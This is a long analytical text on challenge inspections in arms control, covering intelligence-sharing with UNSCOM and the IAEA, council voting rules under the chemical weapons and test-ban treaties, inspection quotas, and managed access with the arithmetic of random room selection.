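Intelligence services did more than send tips to the weapons inspectors in Iraq. The Security Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991 to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and to help the IAEA with the nuclear programme. UNSCOM had no satellites or spies of its own. Governments passed intelligence to a few of its staff and lent it many of its experts, and the United States flew a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft for it.

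The arrangement produced results early. In June 1991 inspectors used intelligence to search for calutrons, large undeclared machines that Iraq had built to enrich uranium. Iraqi soldiers kept them out of one site while trucks removed the equipment. When the inspectors caught up with the trucks at Falluja on 28 June, Iraqi personnel fired warning shots, but the team took photographs. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme the next month.

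By the mid-1990s, UNSCOM was also investigating how Iraq hid things from it. Its inspectors listened to Iraqi radio traffic, with equipment and help from several governments, to learn who moved documents and equipment before a visit. Scott Ritter, the American inspector who led much of this work, later spoke openly about working with Israeli intelligence.

The security organisations suspected of hiding weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, so a recording that could help an inspector find a document store could also help a foreign government bomb or overthrow the Iraqi leadership. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's operations to collect intelligence for its own purposes. American officials replied that the eavesdropping had served the inspections, and UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, denied that it had spied for any government.

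UNSCOM's inspectors had left Iraq the month before, ahead of American and British air strikes, and never returned. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees rather than experts on loan from governments. The spying reports gave Iraq a strong argument against UNSCOM and embarrassed its supporters. But Iraq had obstructed inspectors from the first months, so the reports do not explain all of its resistance.

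Blix, who later led UNMOVIC, insisted that intelligence should pass only from governments to the inspectorate. Under such a rule, governments may share less because they get nothing back. They also never learn whether a tip was useful, which makes it harder to improve the next one.

### Turquzabad

The first public evidence about Turquzabad, a district of Tehran, came from Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. On 27 September 2018, he held up a picture of what he called a "secret atomic warehouse" there, and Iran saw the accusation at the same time as everyone else. According to the BBC's *Iran nuclear deal*, he claimed that 15 kilograms of radioactive material had already left the site.

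The IAEA took samples there in February 2019, nearly five months later, using complementary access rather than a special inspection. Critics thought the agency was too slow. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies is an American think tank that favours pressure on Iran. Its policy brief, FDD (2019), cites commercial images as evidence that Iran began emptying containers and cleaning the site in the summer of 2018 and continued until the inspectors came. The IAEA observed scraping and landscaping from early November. *Presence of Undeclared Natural Uranium at the Turquz-Abad Nuclear Weaponization Storage Location*, a study of the satellite images, describes earth and rubble spread over the places where containers had stood.

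If the FDD brief is right, the speech cannot have caused all of this, because Iran started to empty the warehouse before Netanyahu named it. Iran may have been reacting to Israel's announcement that April that it had taken Iran's secret nuclear archive. The scraping in November came after the speech, so a visit in October might have found clearer evidence on the ground, but it would probably have missed some of the containers.

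Despite the clean-up, the samples contained particles of several types of processed uranium, some low-enriched and others slightly depleted. The IAEA concluded that the containers had held nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment, or both. It also assessed that Iran had dismantled some containers at Turquzabad and moved others, intact, to an unknown place. Iran maintains that it dismantled all of them there. Iran promised to explain what happened to the remains but had not done so by May 2024.

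Inspectors could therefore show that nuclear material had been in the warehouse, but not how much or where it went. The FDD brief explains that sampling can detect less than a microgram of uranium, but each sample shows only what was in the exact spot where inspectors took it.

In June 2025 the IAEA's Board adopted a resolution stating that Iran kept "unknown nuclear material and/or heavily contaminated equipment" at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018 (quoted in Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution*). War broke out the same month. A year later, AP's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026) reported that the agency still could not inspect the nuclear facilities affected by the fighting or say where Iran's stock of enriched uranium was.

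### Wrong and planted intelligence

Iran argues that the IAEA should never have acted on this kind of information. In its June 2025 letter, Iran says the agency's case rests on forged documents from Israel. It does not consider Israel a credible source, because it sees Israel as an enemy and accuses it of sabotage and of killing Iranian nuclear scientists. In March 2020, when Iran was refusing access to two other sites, its ambassador had already said that "fabricated information" from intelligence services creates no obligation to consider a request (AFP, *Iran says 'no obligation' to let UN nuclear watchdog into certain sites*, 2020).

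If a government could refuse an inspection by calling the evidence fabricated, the right to inspect would be worthless, because every guilty government would do so. Inspectors reached the two Iranian sites in August 2020 and found particles of processed uranium at both. Iran's representative had told the IAEA's Board, according to Crisis Group, that one was a farm and the other a desert. The agency later accepted that Iran had offered a possible explanation for the particles at one of the sites, Marivan, but still held that undeclared nuclear work had taken place there.

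Intelligence can still be badly wrong. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. After the invasion that month, American investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, so the stocks that Western governments had warned about did not exist. At Nyongbyon, one of the two sites that looked suspicious enough to visit was not nuclear.

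The Nyongbyon error did little harm, because a short visit corrected it. This is a good argument for a low standard of evidence. If a request only opens an inquiry, and the inspectors report only facts, a false tip should end in a report that finds nothing. But the mistake still harms the inspected state, which has had to admit foreigners to a site that may hold unrelated secrets, and other governments have heard the accusation. A clean report may not end the suspicion, as D.I.R.E. would discover. Iran told the Board that it feared an "endless process" of answering one allegation after another, and a hostile state could easily create one if it lost nothing by making requests.

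A forged tip is less dangerous when inspectors already have evidence of their own. In North Korea, the agency already had questions from its own samples before it used the third party's tip, so a forged tip alone could not have started the case. A right to reply also helps. Under the test-ban treaty, the suspected state has up to 72 hours to explain itself, and the council sees its answer before voting. Both protections are less effective for a hidden site that inspectors have never sampled, because the tip may be the only evidence and asking the state for an explanation also warns it that the site is under suspicion.

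Samples are a good check on forged documents, but not against someone who can also contaminate the site. Iran claims this happened at Turquzabad and at Varamin, a third site where inspectors found uranium. In its letter, Iran says its security authorities have found signs of sabotage. It also says there is no recording because nobody installed cameras at Turquzabad until the media had mentioned the place. The claim is not absurd, since the particles are tiny and Israel had removed an archive from Tehran.

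Other evidence makes sabotage less likely. The IAEA believes, partly from satellite images, that containers were moved from Varamin to Turquzabad, and the samples support this. Iran also altered the ground at Turquzabad shortly before the inspectors came. Iran says that a single poor-quality image cannot prove the containers' route, and that a tenant did some minor work at the site for his landlord. In June 2023 it still said that it had exhausted its efforts to find where the particles came from. A saboteur would have had to plant several kinds of uranium at two places, and Iran would have had to disturb the ground at one of them by coincidence.

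None of these checks corrects for what governments withhold. An intelligence service can pass on accurate tips about its rivals and say nothing about its allies, and the inspectorate will then look mostly at the rivals. The IAEA's old rule against using information that only some states could supply gave some protection against this bias, but left the agency with little chance of finding hidden sites. An inspectorate that buys its own satellite images and takes its own samples can reduce the bias, though it still needs some reason to look at one place before another.

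## Who can start or stop an inspection, and what misuse costs

A hostile state can harass a rival by demanding one inspection after another, so treaties usually let somebody stop a bad request or punish the state that made it. These rules can also block a justified inspection and leave a violation hidden, or fail to stop an abusive one and open a military or commercial site to a rival that had no real suspicion. An inspection is justified if the requesting state has reasonable grounds for it, whatever the inspectors find, so the clean result at Chamberlain does not make the American request abusive.

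How much suspicion should justify an inspection depends on how harmful the two possible errors are. Let *p* be the probability that a request is justified, *B* the harm from blocking a justified inspection, and *A* the harm from allowing an abusive one. Blocking a request has an expected harm of *p* × *B*, and allowing it has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *A*, so allowing it is better when *p* is greater than *A* ÷ (*A* + *B*). If blocking a justified inspection is nine times as harmful as allowing an abusive one, an inspection should go ahead whenever *p* is above 10%. If the two errors are equally harmful, *p* must be above 50%.

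Governments disagree about these values. A government with many secret laboratories will worry more about abusive visits than one with few secrets and a dangerous neighbour. Council members also vote for reasons unrelated to the evidence, such as loyalty to an ally, so drafters need a rule that still works when some votes are political.

### Red-light and green-light votes

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless enough council members vote to stop it, which is called a red-light vote. The Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty, concluded a few years later, has a green-light vote, so an inspection goes ahead only if enough members vote to approve it. The IAEA and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran have different procedures.

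| Agreement | Who can start an inspection | Who can stop or approve it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any treaty party | Three-quarters of all 41 council members can stop it | 12 hours from the council's receipt of the request |
| Test-ban treaty (not in force) | Any treaty party | 30 of 51 council members must approve it | 96 hours from the council's receipt of the request |
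| IAEA special inspection | The agency | If the state objects, the 35-member Board of Governors can call for access | None |
| Iran deal of 2015 (defunct) | The IAEA | If Iran and the agency disagree, five of eight commission members can decide what Iran must do | 24 days from the request for access |

Stopping a chemical inspection takes 31 votes on the 41-member council, because the convention requires a three-quarters majority of "all its members". The requesting state and the inspected state may not take part in the decision, but excluding them does not lower the threshold. If both have seats on the council, 31 of the remaining 39 members (79%) must vote to stop it, so nine members can let the inspection go ahead by voting no, abstaining or staying away.

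The disputants in a test-ban case may speak in the council but not vote. If both have seats, 30 of the other 49 members (61%) must approve the inspection, so 20 can block it by withholding their votes. Each disputant without a seat leaves one more member free to vote, which raises by one the number needed to block a test-ban inspection or to prevent the council from stopping a chemical one. If neither has a seat, those numbers are 22 and 11.

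The two rules differ most when many members have no firm view. Suppose that 25 of the 49 voting members of the test-ban council support an inspection, eight oppose it and 16 abstain. Supporters outnumber opponents three to one, but the request fails because it needs 30 votes. If the chemical council divided in similar proportions, with 20 members for the inspection, six against and 13 abstaining, the inspection would go ahead, because stopping it takes 31 votes.

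Seats on the test-ban council are divided among six regional groups. The three largest are Africa with ten seats, North America and Western Europe with ten, and Latin America and the Caribbean with nine. Together they have only 29 votes, so a request needs support from at least four regions. That protects a state from an accusation that only one bloc believes. But the accuser has just four days to persuade governments on several continents, and some of those governments may lack the experts to judge seismic data for themselves.

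The US National Academies conceded that the council may demand evidence so strong that it never calls an inspection (quoted in Chalmers and Wingo, *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, 2024).

Once the test-ban council has approved an inspection, the team sends a progress report within 25 days, and the inspection continues unless a majority of all members (26) vote within 72 hours to end it. The council therefore uses a green-light vote to start an inspection and a red-light vote to stop one. The team needs another 26 votes before it can drill, and 26 more before it can stay beyond 60 days, up to a limit of 130. With both states in the dispute excluded, 24 members can prevent either step by withholding their votes. The chemical council has no such later votes, so after the first 12 hours it can follow the case but cannot stop the inspection.

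### When the suspect has allies

If 20 members of the test-ban council will not act against a suspected state because they are its allies, customers or neighbours, they can block the inspection by abstaining, without defending the suspect or disputing the evidence. In the chemical council, the same 20 would have to vote to stop the inspection, and they would need 11 more votes. They would also have to take the position, within 12 hours of receiving the request, that it was frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention, which many governments would find harder to explain than an abstention.

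The red-light vote also helps an accuser with few allies. A small state that suspects a powerful neighbour may not find 30 governments willing to offend that neighbour, even if its evidence is good, but it might find nine that would rather not vote. The rule helps malicious accusers in the same way. A few hostile governments could take turns making weak requests about one rival, which would need to find 31 votes against each request.

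Under either rule, a powerful suspect will pressure undecided members. With a green-light vote, it only has to persuade them to do nothing, whereas with a red-light vote it has to persuade nearly all of them to act, and quickly. The red-light vote therefore protects better against a violator with allies, but less well against an accuser with allies. No council has yet used either rule on a real request, so the arithmetic shows what members could do but not how they would behave.

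### The IAEA's Board

The IAEA's Director General can request a special inspection without a vote, but a state that objects can take the dispute to the Board, as Simpson (2008) explains in *IAEA special inspections after Israel's raid on Syria*. The Board normally decides by a majority of members present and voting, so abstentions do not count for either side.

A Director General who expects the Board to reject a special inspection may never request one. In February 1992, the Board reaffirmed the agency's right to special inspections but added that the agency should use them only rarely. Five months after Israel bombed the suspected Syrian reactor, Simpson argued that a rejected request would damage the agency's credibility more than never making one. She thought a special inspection in Syria was unlikely unless concrete evidence appeared.

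Heinonen (2010), a former head of safeguards at the agency, read "rarely" differently in *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria*. He argued that special inspections are rare because most states cooperate, and that the agency should use one whenever cooperation fails. By then inspectors had found uranium particles at the bombed Syrian site, and Syria was withholding access to related places and people, but the agency still did not request a special inspection. A suspected state with allies on the Board can therefore benefit even if the Board never votes.

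### The 24-day procedure in the Iran deal

The IAEA's ordinary rules set no deadline for settling a dispute over access. The governments that negotiated the 2015 deal with Iran added one for undeclared sites. Its terms are in an annex to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015):

- Before the clock starts, the IAEA tells Iran why it is concerned about a site and asks for an explanation. This stage has no time limit.
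- If the explanation does not settle the matter, the IAEA requests access in writing and gives its reasons. Iran may propose another way to resolve the concern, and the two sides have 14 days from the request to agree.
- If they fail, a Joint Commission of the deal's participants has up to seven days. It decides by consensus or by five of its eight votes.
- Iran then has three days to do what the commission has advised.

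The "24 days" (14 + 7 + 3) therefore exclude the time spent on explanations. They also do not guarantee a visit, because the commission advises on the "necessary means" to resolve the concern, which could be something other than access.

Only the IAEA could start the process, so a government that suspected a violation had to convince the agency first. The National Iranian American Council, an advocacy group, lists the commission's members as the United States, Britain, France, Germany, the European Union, China, Russia and Iran. Iran, the suspected country, had a vote, unlike suspects in the chemical and test-ban councils. But the United States and the Europeans had five of the eight votes, so they could outvote Iran, China and Russia if they all voted the same way.

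That majority depended on all five. The voting rule was designed around their alliance, and it stopped working as intended when the United States, the largest member, left the deal in May 2018. The Europeans then had four votes and would have needed China, Russia or Iran itself to reach five.

The deal is now defunct (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). In September 2025, after the June war, Iran and the IAEA agreed on a new framework for inspections. Iran ended it that November, when the IAEA's Board demanded information about Iran's enriched uranium and the bombed sites (Colorado Politics, *Iran ends cooperation with UN watchdog IAEA seeking nuclear inspections*, 2025). The Board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026. Two months later, the agency reported that it had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant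 in the previous quarter (The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end 'stonewalling' on nuclear site inspections* covers the Board meeting).

Iran says that inspections cannot resume while the United States threatens to attack its nuclear facilities, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed*. Western governments reply that nothing technical prevents a visit. The IAEA does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran told it about before the June 2025 war. Voting rules and deadlines can settle a dispute only if the suspected state still accepts them.

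### Checks on a request and penalties for abuse

Both treaties limit what a request can be about. The head of the chemical inspectorate writes the inspectors' instructions, which must conform to the request. The only purpose of a test-ban inspection is to establish whether a nuclear explosion took place and, if possible, who was responsible. These limits make it harder for an accuser to turn an inspection into a general search for secrets, but they do little to stop it from inventing a suspicion about a building it wants to see.

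Some governments wanted to screen requests for test-ban inspections before they reached a vote. Chalmers and Wingo describe a long dispute over whether the accusing state must first ask the suspected state to explain. Some wanted this "as a rule", with technical advisers judging the answer before the council considered an inspection. Others objected that the signs of a test fade quickly, so inspectors could lose evidence during the delay.

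The final text of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty says only that states should seek clarification "whenever possible" before requesting an inspection, but a request must include the results or explain why the accuser did not seek clarification. Israel, India and Pakistan were among the states that wanted to make this step compulsory. None of the three has ratified the treaty, which cannot enter into force until they do.

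The test-ban treaty also lets a state refuse simultaneous inspections on its territory. A hostile group of governments would therefore have to wait for one inspection to end before the next could begin. A government with a genuine accusation might have to wait too, and an inspection can last more than four months.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the council considers penalties after the event. If it finds that a state has abused its right to request an inspection, it must consider whether that state should bear any of the "financial implications". This phrase could cover only the inspectorate's costs or also the inspected state's losses, so it is unclear whether it would allow for D.I.R.E.'s compensation. The article on challenge inspections contains no provision for suspending an abuser's right to make more requests.

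The test-ban treaty has stronger penalties. If the council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, or ends an inspection for that reason, it can:

- make the accuser pay for the inspectorate's preparations;
- suspend its right to request inspections for a time;
- suspend its right to serve on the council for a time.

Suspending the right to request inspections is probably a more serious threat to a rich government than charging it for the inspection, because it could easily afford the inspection team's air fares. A poor government might worry about the bill even when its suspicion is honest. The drawback of suspension is that the state cannot request an inspection if it later has a good reason to.

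An accuser's allies can also block a penalty. In the chemical council, a finding of abuse needs the same 28 votes as a finding that the suspect broke the treaty, so 14 members can block either finding by withholding their votes, and a badly divided council may reach neither. The test-ban council needs 34 of its 51 votes for decisions of substance, so with both disputants excluded, 16 members can protect the accuser.

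Abuse would also be hard to prove. An accuser can say it believed its informant, and it may refuse to identify the source. The council would have to show that the accuser had no real suspicion, not merely that inspectors found nothing. Penalties can therefore deter obvious harassment better than they can deter requests based on weak but plausible evidence. If penalties were easier to impose, they would also discourage honest governments from requesting inspections, because those governments cannot be sure in advance that inspectors will find anything.

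### Quotas and their use

Three European agreements on conventional forces use quotas to limit abuse of inspections. Two of them, the Stockholm and Vienna Documents, are political commitments rather than treaties. Their inspections mainly check that states have reported large exercises and troop movements.

The Stockholm Document of 1986 required each state to accept up to three inspections a year, with no more than one from the same state. No council voted on the requests. Joseph Schärli, who took part in the negotiations, had counted 18 inspections when he wrote about them. The inspection reports suggested that in all 18 the states wanted to follow the rules, but he had heard rumours that some visits were not conducted in the right spirit.

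The Vienna Document replaced it in 1990, and the current version dates from 2011. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose members adopted it, gives the same limit of three inspections a year and says some sensitive areas are excluded. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document*, states also receive separate evaluation visits to check the information they have exchanged about their forces.

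So few inspections are allowed each year that three governments friendly to a suspected state could use up the quota by inspecting it themselves, leaving none for other governments.

The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) set larger quotas that grew with the size of a state's forces. It limited tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. After the first years of reductions, the number of declared-site inspections each state had to accept per year was 15% of its number of "objects of verification", mainly military units and storage sites. The quota for challenge inspections of other areas was 23% of the declared-site quota. A state with 100 objects of verification would therefore receive up to 15 declared-site inspections and about three challenge inspections a year.

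The CFE challenge inspection was weaker than the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention because the inspected state could refuse it. A state that refused had to offer reasonable assurance that the area contained none of the weapons the treaty limited. The parties still carried out more than 4,000 inspections by December 2007, when Russia suspended its participation and stopped accepting them. NATO members stopped applying the treaty to Russia in 2011. Russia withdrew in November 2023, and NATO members suspended the treaty in response.

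The Vienna Document lasted longer but failed at a critical time. In 2021 Ukraine asked Russia to explain the build-up of forces near their shared border. Russia replied that it had no obligation to answer, according to the Arms Control Association, but it accepted a Swiss inspection in the Voronezh and Belgorod regions. Russian officers inspected Latvian forces late that year. Latvia was due to inspect the Bryansk and Smolensk regions from 24 to 29 January 2022, but Russia refused, citing COVID-19 restrictions, according to the Wikipedia article *Vienna Document*. Russia then stopped hosting inspections, and it invaded Ukraine on 24 February.

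The Latvian inspectors could not have prevented the invasion, and satellites had already shown the build-up, but their visit might have added detail about what the units were preparing to do. The refusal was a warning, but a weak one, because the pandemic gave Russia an excuse that other governments could not easily disprove and that no council had the power to examine.

Belarus, from which some of the invading troops came, later told the OSCE that it was resuming verification but would decide on foreign inspections "on a parity basis", according to the Belarusian news service Pozirk. This makes accepting inspections conditional on other states doing the same, rather than a duty. A government that wants to keep inspectors out can then do so once another state refuses one of its own requests.

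### The draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate. From 1995 to 2001, its parties negotiated a protocol that would have created one, with declarations, visits and investigations. They disagreed over whether an investigation should need the council's approval or go ahead unless the council objected.

Tibor Tóth, the Hungarian diplomat who chaired the talks, issued a compromise text in the spring of 2001. Investigations of an alleged attack or a suspicious outbreak of disease would generally go ahead unless the council voted to stop them (a red-light vote). An investigation of a suspect facility, the closest equivalent to a challenge inspection, would need a green light from a majority of the council.

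The division makes sense given the two errors. At the site of an attack, the evidence may disappear within days, the victims' government usually wants help, and inspectors are unlikely to see many secrets. A suspect laboratory may belong to a drug company or a military programme that develops vaccines, so an abusive visit could do more harm. But a secret weapons programme would be in a laboratory or factory, where the compromise made it easier for a suspect's allies to block an inspection.

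On 25 July 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not accept the draft protocol and that further changes would not make it acceptable. The United States argued that the protocol would not reliably detect or deter a weapons programme, because the same equipment can make both vaccines and weapons. It also argued that inspections would endanger commercial secrets and defensive research, and that the protocol could weaken controls on exports of sensitive equipment.

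The protocol's supporters, who included European governments, expressed regret and defended it. They believed that declarations and the risk of an investigation would make cheating harder, although they had never expected inspections to provide certainty. They also believed the rules on access and voting would protect honest laboratories.

The two American objections are consistent, because inspectors could see too little to find a weapons programme and still see enough to steal a secret. A visitor might learn how a company grows a particular microbe without being able to tell what the company intends to do with it. The green-light vote could reduce the risk to secrets by blocking unfounded requests, but it did not help inspectors recognise a weapons programme, so concessions on voting could answer only part of the American case.

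In December 2001, at the convention's review conference, the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate. The conference adjourned for a year without agreement, and governments never resumed work on Tóth's text.

A state that suspects a violation can still complain to the UN Security Council. Russia did so in October 2022, alleging that the United States and Ukraine were running military biological programmes in Ukraine, and asked the council to set up a commission to investigate. Both countries denied the allegation. On 2 November, Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal needed nine votes in favour, so the abstentions alone were enough to defeat it. Russia and the United States could both vote, whereas the rules on requests for chemical inspections would have excluded them as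 accuser and accused.

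## Managed access and the protection of secrets

A challenge inspection can take inspectors to places that hold secrets unrelated to what they are looking for. In *Inspections on Request*, Cooper (1990) gives a nuclear missile assembly plant and a military command complex as possible examples. Cooper was technical adviser to the British delegation that helped negotiate the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention's detailed rules on managed access, originally a British idea, are meant to let inspectors into such places.

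### What the inspected state owes in return

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected state must allow "the greatest degree of access", though it negotiates with the inspectors how much they see in each place. It may shield unrelated secrets, but it must then make "every reasonable effort" to show that what it shielded has nothing to do with the suspected violation. It may not use this right to hide a breach of the treaty.

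Suppose inspectors find a large object under a cloth, and the host says it is part of a radar. The host could lift a corner of the cloth or let the inspectors look into the room from the doorway, both of which the convention suggests. The inspectors only need to see that the object is not a vessel for making nerve agent, so they don't need to learn how the radar works, or even whether it is a radar.

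A state that has made every reasonable effort has met its duty, even if the inspectors still have doubts. The convention does not define "reasonable", so the Executive Council has to judge from the inspectors' report whether the state tried hard enough.

The inspectors must begin with the least intrusive methods they consider acceptable. They may not seek or record information that clearly has nothing to do with the suspicion, and they may not keep any they collect by accident.

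### The tools

The convention gives examples of protective measures and leaves room for others:

- The host can remove sensitive papers from offices.
- It can shroud equipment, stores and displays. The British Ministry of Defence, in *MOD Facility Security Clearance Policy and Guidance* (2024), advises its suppliers to disguise "tell-tale bulges" as well, since a cover can still show the shape of what is under it.
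- It can log off computers and turn off instruments that display data.
- It can limit the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals on the convention's lists, or the substances these break down into.
- It can ask the inspectors to choose a certain number or percentage of buildings, or of rooms inside a sensitive building, and to enter only those. This is called random selective access.
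- In exceptional cases, it can admit only individual inspectors to part of the site. The team might wait at the door of a pilot plant, for example, while one member walks through it.

Limiting sample analysis to listed chemicals leaves a serious gap, because a plant that makes a new nerve agent can still get a clean result. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site explains that the convention bans all toxic chemicals intended as weapons, including new ones not on its lists.

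According to Tucker, the OPCW also requires its inspectors to use "blinding" software, which limits the results they can see. It has five levels, each hiding more than the last. At the highest level, the machine shows only whether the sample contains a Schedule 1 chemical, without naming it. The chemist cannot tell whether the match is exact or partial, or even whether the machine is working properly. The host and the team agree on a level in advance, and a team that later wants more detail needs a second machine. The workshop participants preferred to show the full results and let the host watch the analysis. They would send samples that might contain new agents to an outside laboratory.

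### The British trials

Britain tested managed access at its own sites that held secrets before the Chemical Weapons Convention existed. In November 1990 a defence minister told Parliament that Britain had just finished a two-year programme of six practice challenge inspections at government-owned sites (Hansard, 1990). He said it was the first country to do practical work on the subject. Britain had already presented the results in Geneva that July, in *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (United Kingdom, 1990).

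Cooper recalls that the early trials went badly. Inspectors had to fight for access "inch by inch", and sometimes found that a building they had fought to enter was empty. This made them more suspicious, and they demanded to see more. The British devised random selective access to avoid these arguments.

One inspection at a Royal Air Force station that stored nuclear weapons used managed access. The hosts told the inspectors to pick 20% of the storage bunkers, and some of those they picked contained nuclear weapons. The inspectors then waited while staff covered the features that would have revealed too much. The staff accepted checks as they went in and out, to show that they were not taking anything away. The inspectors saw inside bunkers of their own choice but could not work out how many weapons the station held.

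Another site designed and produced components for nuclear weapons. The hosts divided its most sensitive building into about forty zones, which did not always follow the walls, and let the inspectors choose up to 20% of them to enter. They subdivided some zones and offered the inspectors another choice among the parts. They also used shrouds extensively, and by Cooper's account each covered object or area was considered too small to contain anything relevant to chemical weapons. According to Cooper, even an inspector who was a nuclear scientist could not work out what the building was for.

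John Walker, a Foreign Office official, summarised the lessons for Tucker's workshop in 2002. He concluded that a host can offer some form of access to any building, however sensitive, but has to prepare the site carefully. Cooper advised hosts to decide beforehand exactly which part of a missile, aircraft or room must stay hidden, and then to offer more access in stages until only that part is off limits. When hosts seemed too helpful, inspectors suspected that somebody was steering them.

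Six trials by one government cannot prove that the lesson holds for every building. They are also better evidence about protecting secrets than about detecting cheating. Cooper describes how the hosts satisfied the inspectors, but not a trial in which the hosts hid a mock chemical weapon to see if the inspectors would find it.

### The arithmetic of random selection

Cooper goes too far in arguing that the inspectors' free choice of zones, which the hosts could not have predicted, in effect ruled out chemical weapons in any of them. If one of forty zones had held a weapon and the inspectors had entered eight, they would have had only a 20% chance of entering the right one.

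A smaller building shows how the calculation works. Suppose it has 20 rooms, two of them illicit, and the inspectors choose five at random. The chance that the first room is innocent is 18 in 20. If it is, 17 of the remaining 19 rooms are innocent, and so on. The chance that all five are innocent is:

(18/20) × (17/19) × (16/18) × (15/17) × (14/16) = 0.553

The chance of entering at least one illicit room is therefore 1 − 0.553 = 0.447, or about 45%. To raise it above 90%, the inspectors would have to enter 14 of the 20 rooms, which would leave the host with few secrets. The chance depends heavily on how much of the building the violation occupies:

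| Illicit rooms out of 20 | Inspectors enter 4 | Inspectors enter 5 | Inspectors enter 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 37% | 45% | 76% |
| 5 | 72% | 81% | 98% |

Random selection is therefore much better at detecting a production line spread over several rooms than munitions stored in a single room. The percentages are also upper limits on the chance of detection, because inspectors can enter the right room and find its contents shrouded.

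Inspectors can do better than these figures if they have information to guide their choice, such as a tip about one room or unusually heavy ventilation on one floor. Random selection works best when the spaces look the same from outside and have the same purpose, as bunkers do. The workshop participants thought it was probably the wrong method for D.I.R.E.'s research laboratory, where the team agreed to enter five of 15 rooms, chosen at random. Several would have walked the team through the whole building with the doors open before it picked its five.

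### Constitutional limits on searches

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires the inspected state to allow the greatest degree of access "taking into account any constitutional obligations" on property rights, searches and seizures. In the United States, if an owner refuses entry, the criminal warrant must specify the place and purpose of the search. Most other countries do not require a magistrate's warrant, according to Tucker.

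A warrant could be difficult to get. The Fourth Amendment requires probable cause, but under the convention the requesting state only has to describe its concern and the information behind it. If that state has withheld its best intelligence to protect a source, the American government may have little to show a judge. Without a warrant, it would still have to offer the inspectors another way to resolve the suspicion.

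American officials can also limit inspectors' access outside the fence by drawing the perimeter partly or wholly along public land, so that inspectors watching the exits do not have to stand on private property.

In October 1998, Congress added a much broader exception when it passed the law that carries out the convention. Under the US Code's *National security exception* (2019), the President may deny a request to inspect any American facility if he determines that the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security. A neighbouring section makes it unlawful for anyone else to wilfully refuse entry to an authorised inspection.

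The exception in American law that lets the President refuse an inspection is hard to reconcile with the convention's rule against refusal. A state cannot use its own law to excuse a breach of a treaty, so a President who turned inspectors away would probably put the United States in violation. Other governments could also cite the American law when they wanted to keep inspectors out.

### The requesting state's observer

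The inspection team may not include citizens of the requesting state or the inspected state. The observer is therefore the only person on the visit who works for the requesting state. The team must keep the observer informed of its findings and consider his recommendations, though it does not have to follow them. He can also give the team intelligence in confidence, which may help it decide which building to enter first.

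The observer is useful to the inspectors but worries the host. He does not have the inspectors' duty to protect sensitive information, and he may contact his embassy throughout the inspection, using equipment the host must provide. In the Chamberlain scenario, the observer is a chemist from the US Department of Defense.

The host protects itself mainly by deciding how much of the site the observer sees. It can keep the observer out of a room that the inspectors enter, but it cannot stop the inspectors from telling the observer what they found there about chemical weapons. The inspectors must therefore leave any unrelated secrets they have seen out of their briefings.

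If the hosts shut the observer out completely, he cannot assure his government that the inspection was thorough, and he may accuse them of hiding something. In a British mock inspection, the organisers gave an energetic person this role and a list of intelligence to collect. The hosts confined him to a small room for the whole visit, so he called a press conference and angrily declared that they were hiding essential information. The workshop participants concluded that an observer should see enough to confirm that the inspectors did a thorough job.

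### Hiding evidence behind a shroud

The most obvious weakness of managed access is that the host decides what to call a secret. A guilty host can cover its production equipment, describe it as part of a missile and offer the inspectors a different building. Tucker warns against treating managed access as a "panacea", because it mainly benefits the inspected state.

The best reply to the concern that managed access lets a host hide violations is that the host must still offer other evidence about whatever it covers. An honest host can usually do this without revealing the secret, as the British did with nuclear weapons. A host that is hiding a violation cannot show that the covered item is harmless, so it must keep making excuses, which the inspectors will record.

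A state's refusal to open a building is stronger evidence of guilt when honest states rarely refuse. Suppose, with invented figures, that one suspected state in five is guilty and that 60% of guilty states would keep a certain building closed to the end of an inspection. If 10% of honest states would do the same, then 60% of the states that keep it closed are guilty. If 30% of honest states would, the share falls to a third. Practice inspections therefore do more than protect secrets. They also help honest governments find ways to grant access, which makes a refusal more suspicious. A national security exception like the American one makes a refusal less suspicious, because honest states can use it too.

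The reply is weaker when the host allows partial access. A cheating state that opens every building, shrouds a few objects and permits a limited sample may look much like an honest but nervous one, and the inspectors may leave with doubts, as they did at Chamberlain. A few sealed munitions would be easier to hide this way than a large production plant, as they would be in a clean-up before the inspection.

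### Spying under cover of an inspection

Governments with secrets worry that inspectors will use their access to spy. The Ministry of Defence warns its suppliers that some chemical weapons inspectors and observers may try to collect intelligence. For inspections under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, it tells suppliers to assume that every team includes at least one intelligence officer, and that inspectors may pretend not to understand English so that they can listen to conversations. Its guidance still covered these inspections in 2024, after NATO members had suspended the treaty.

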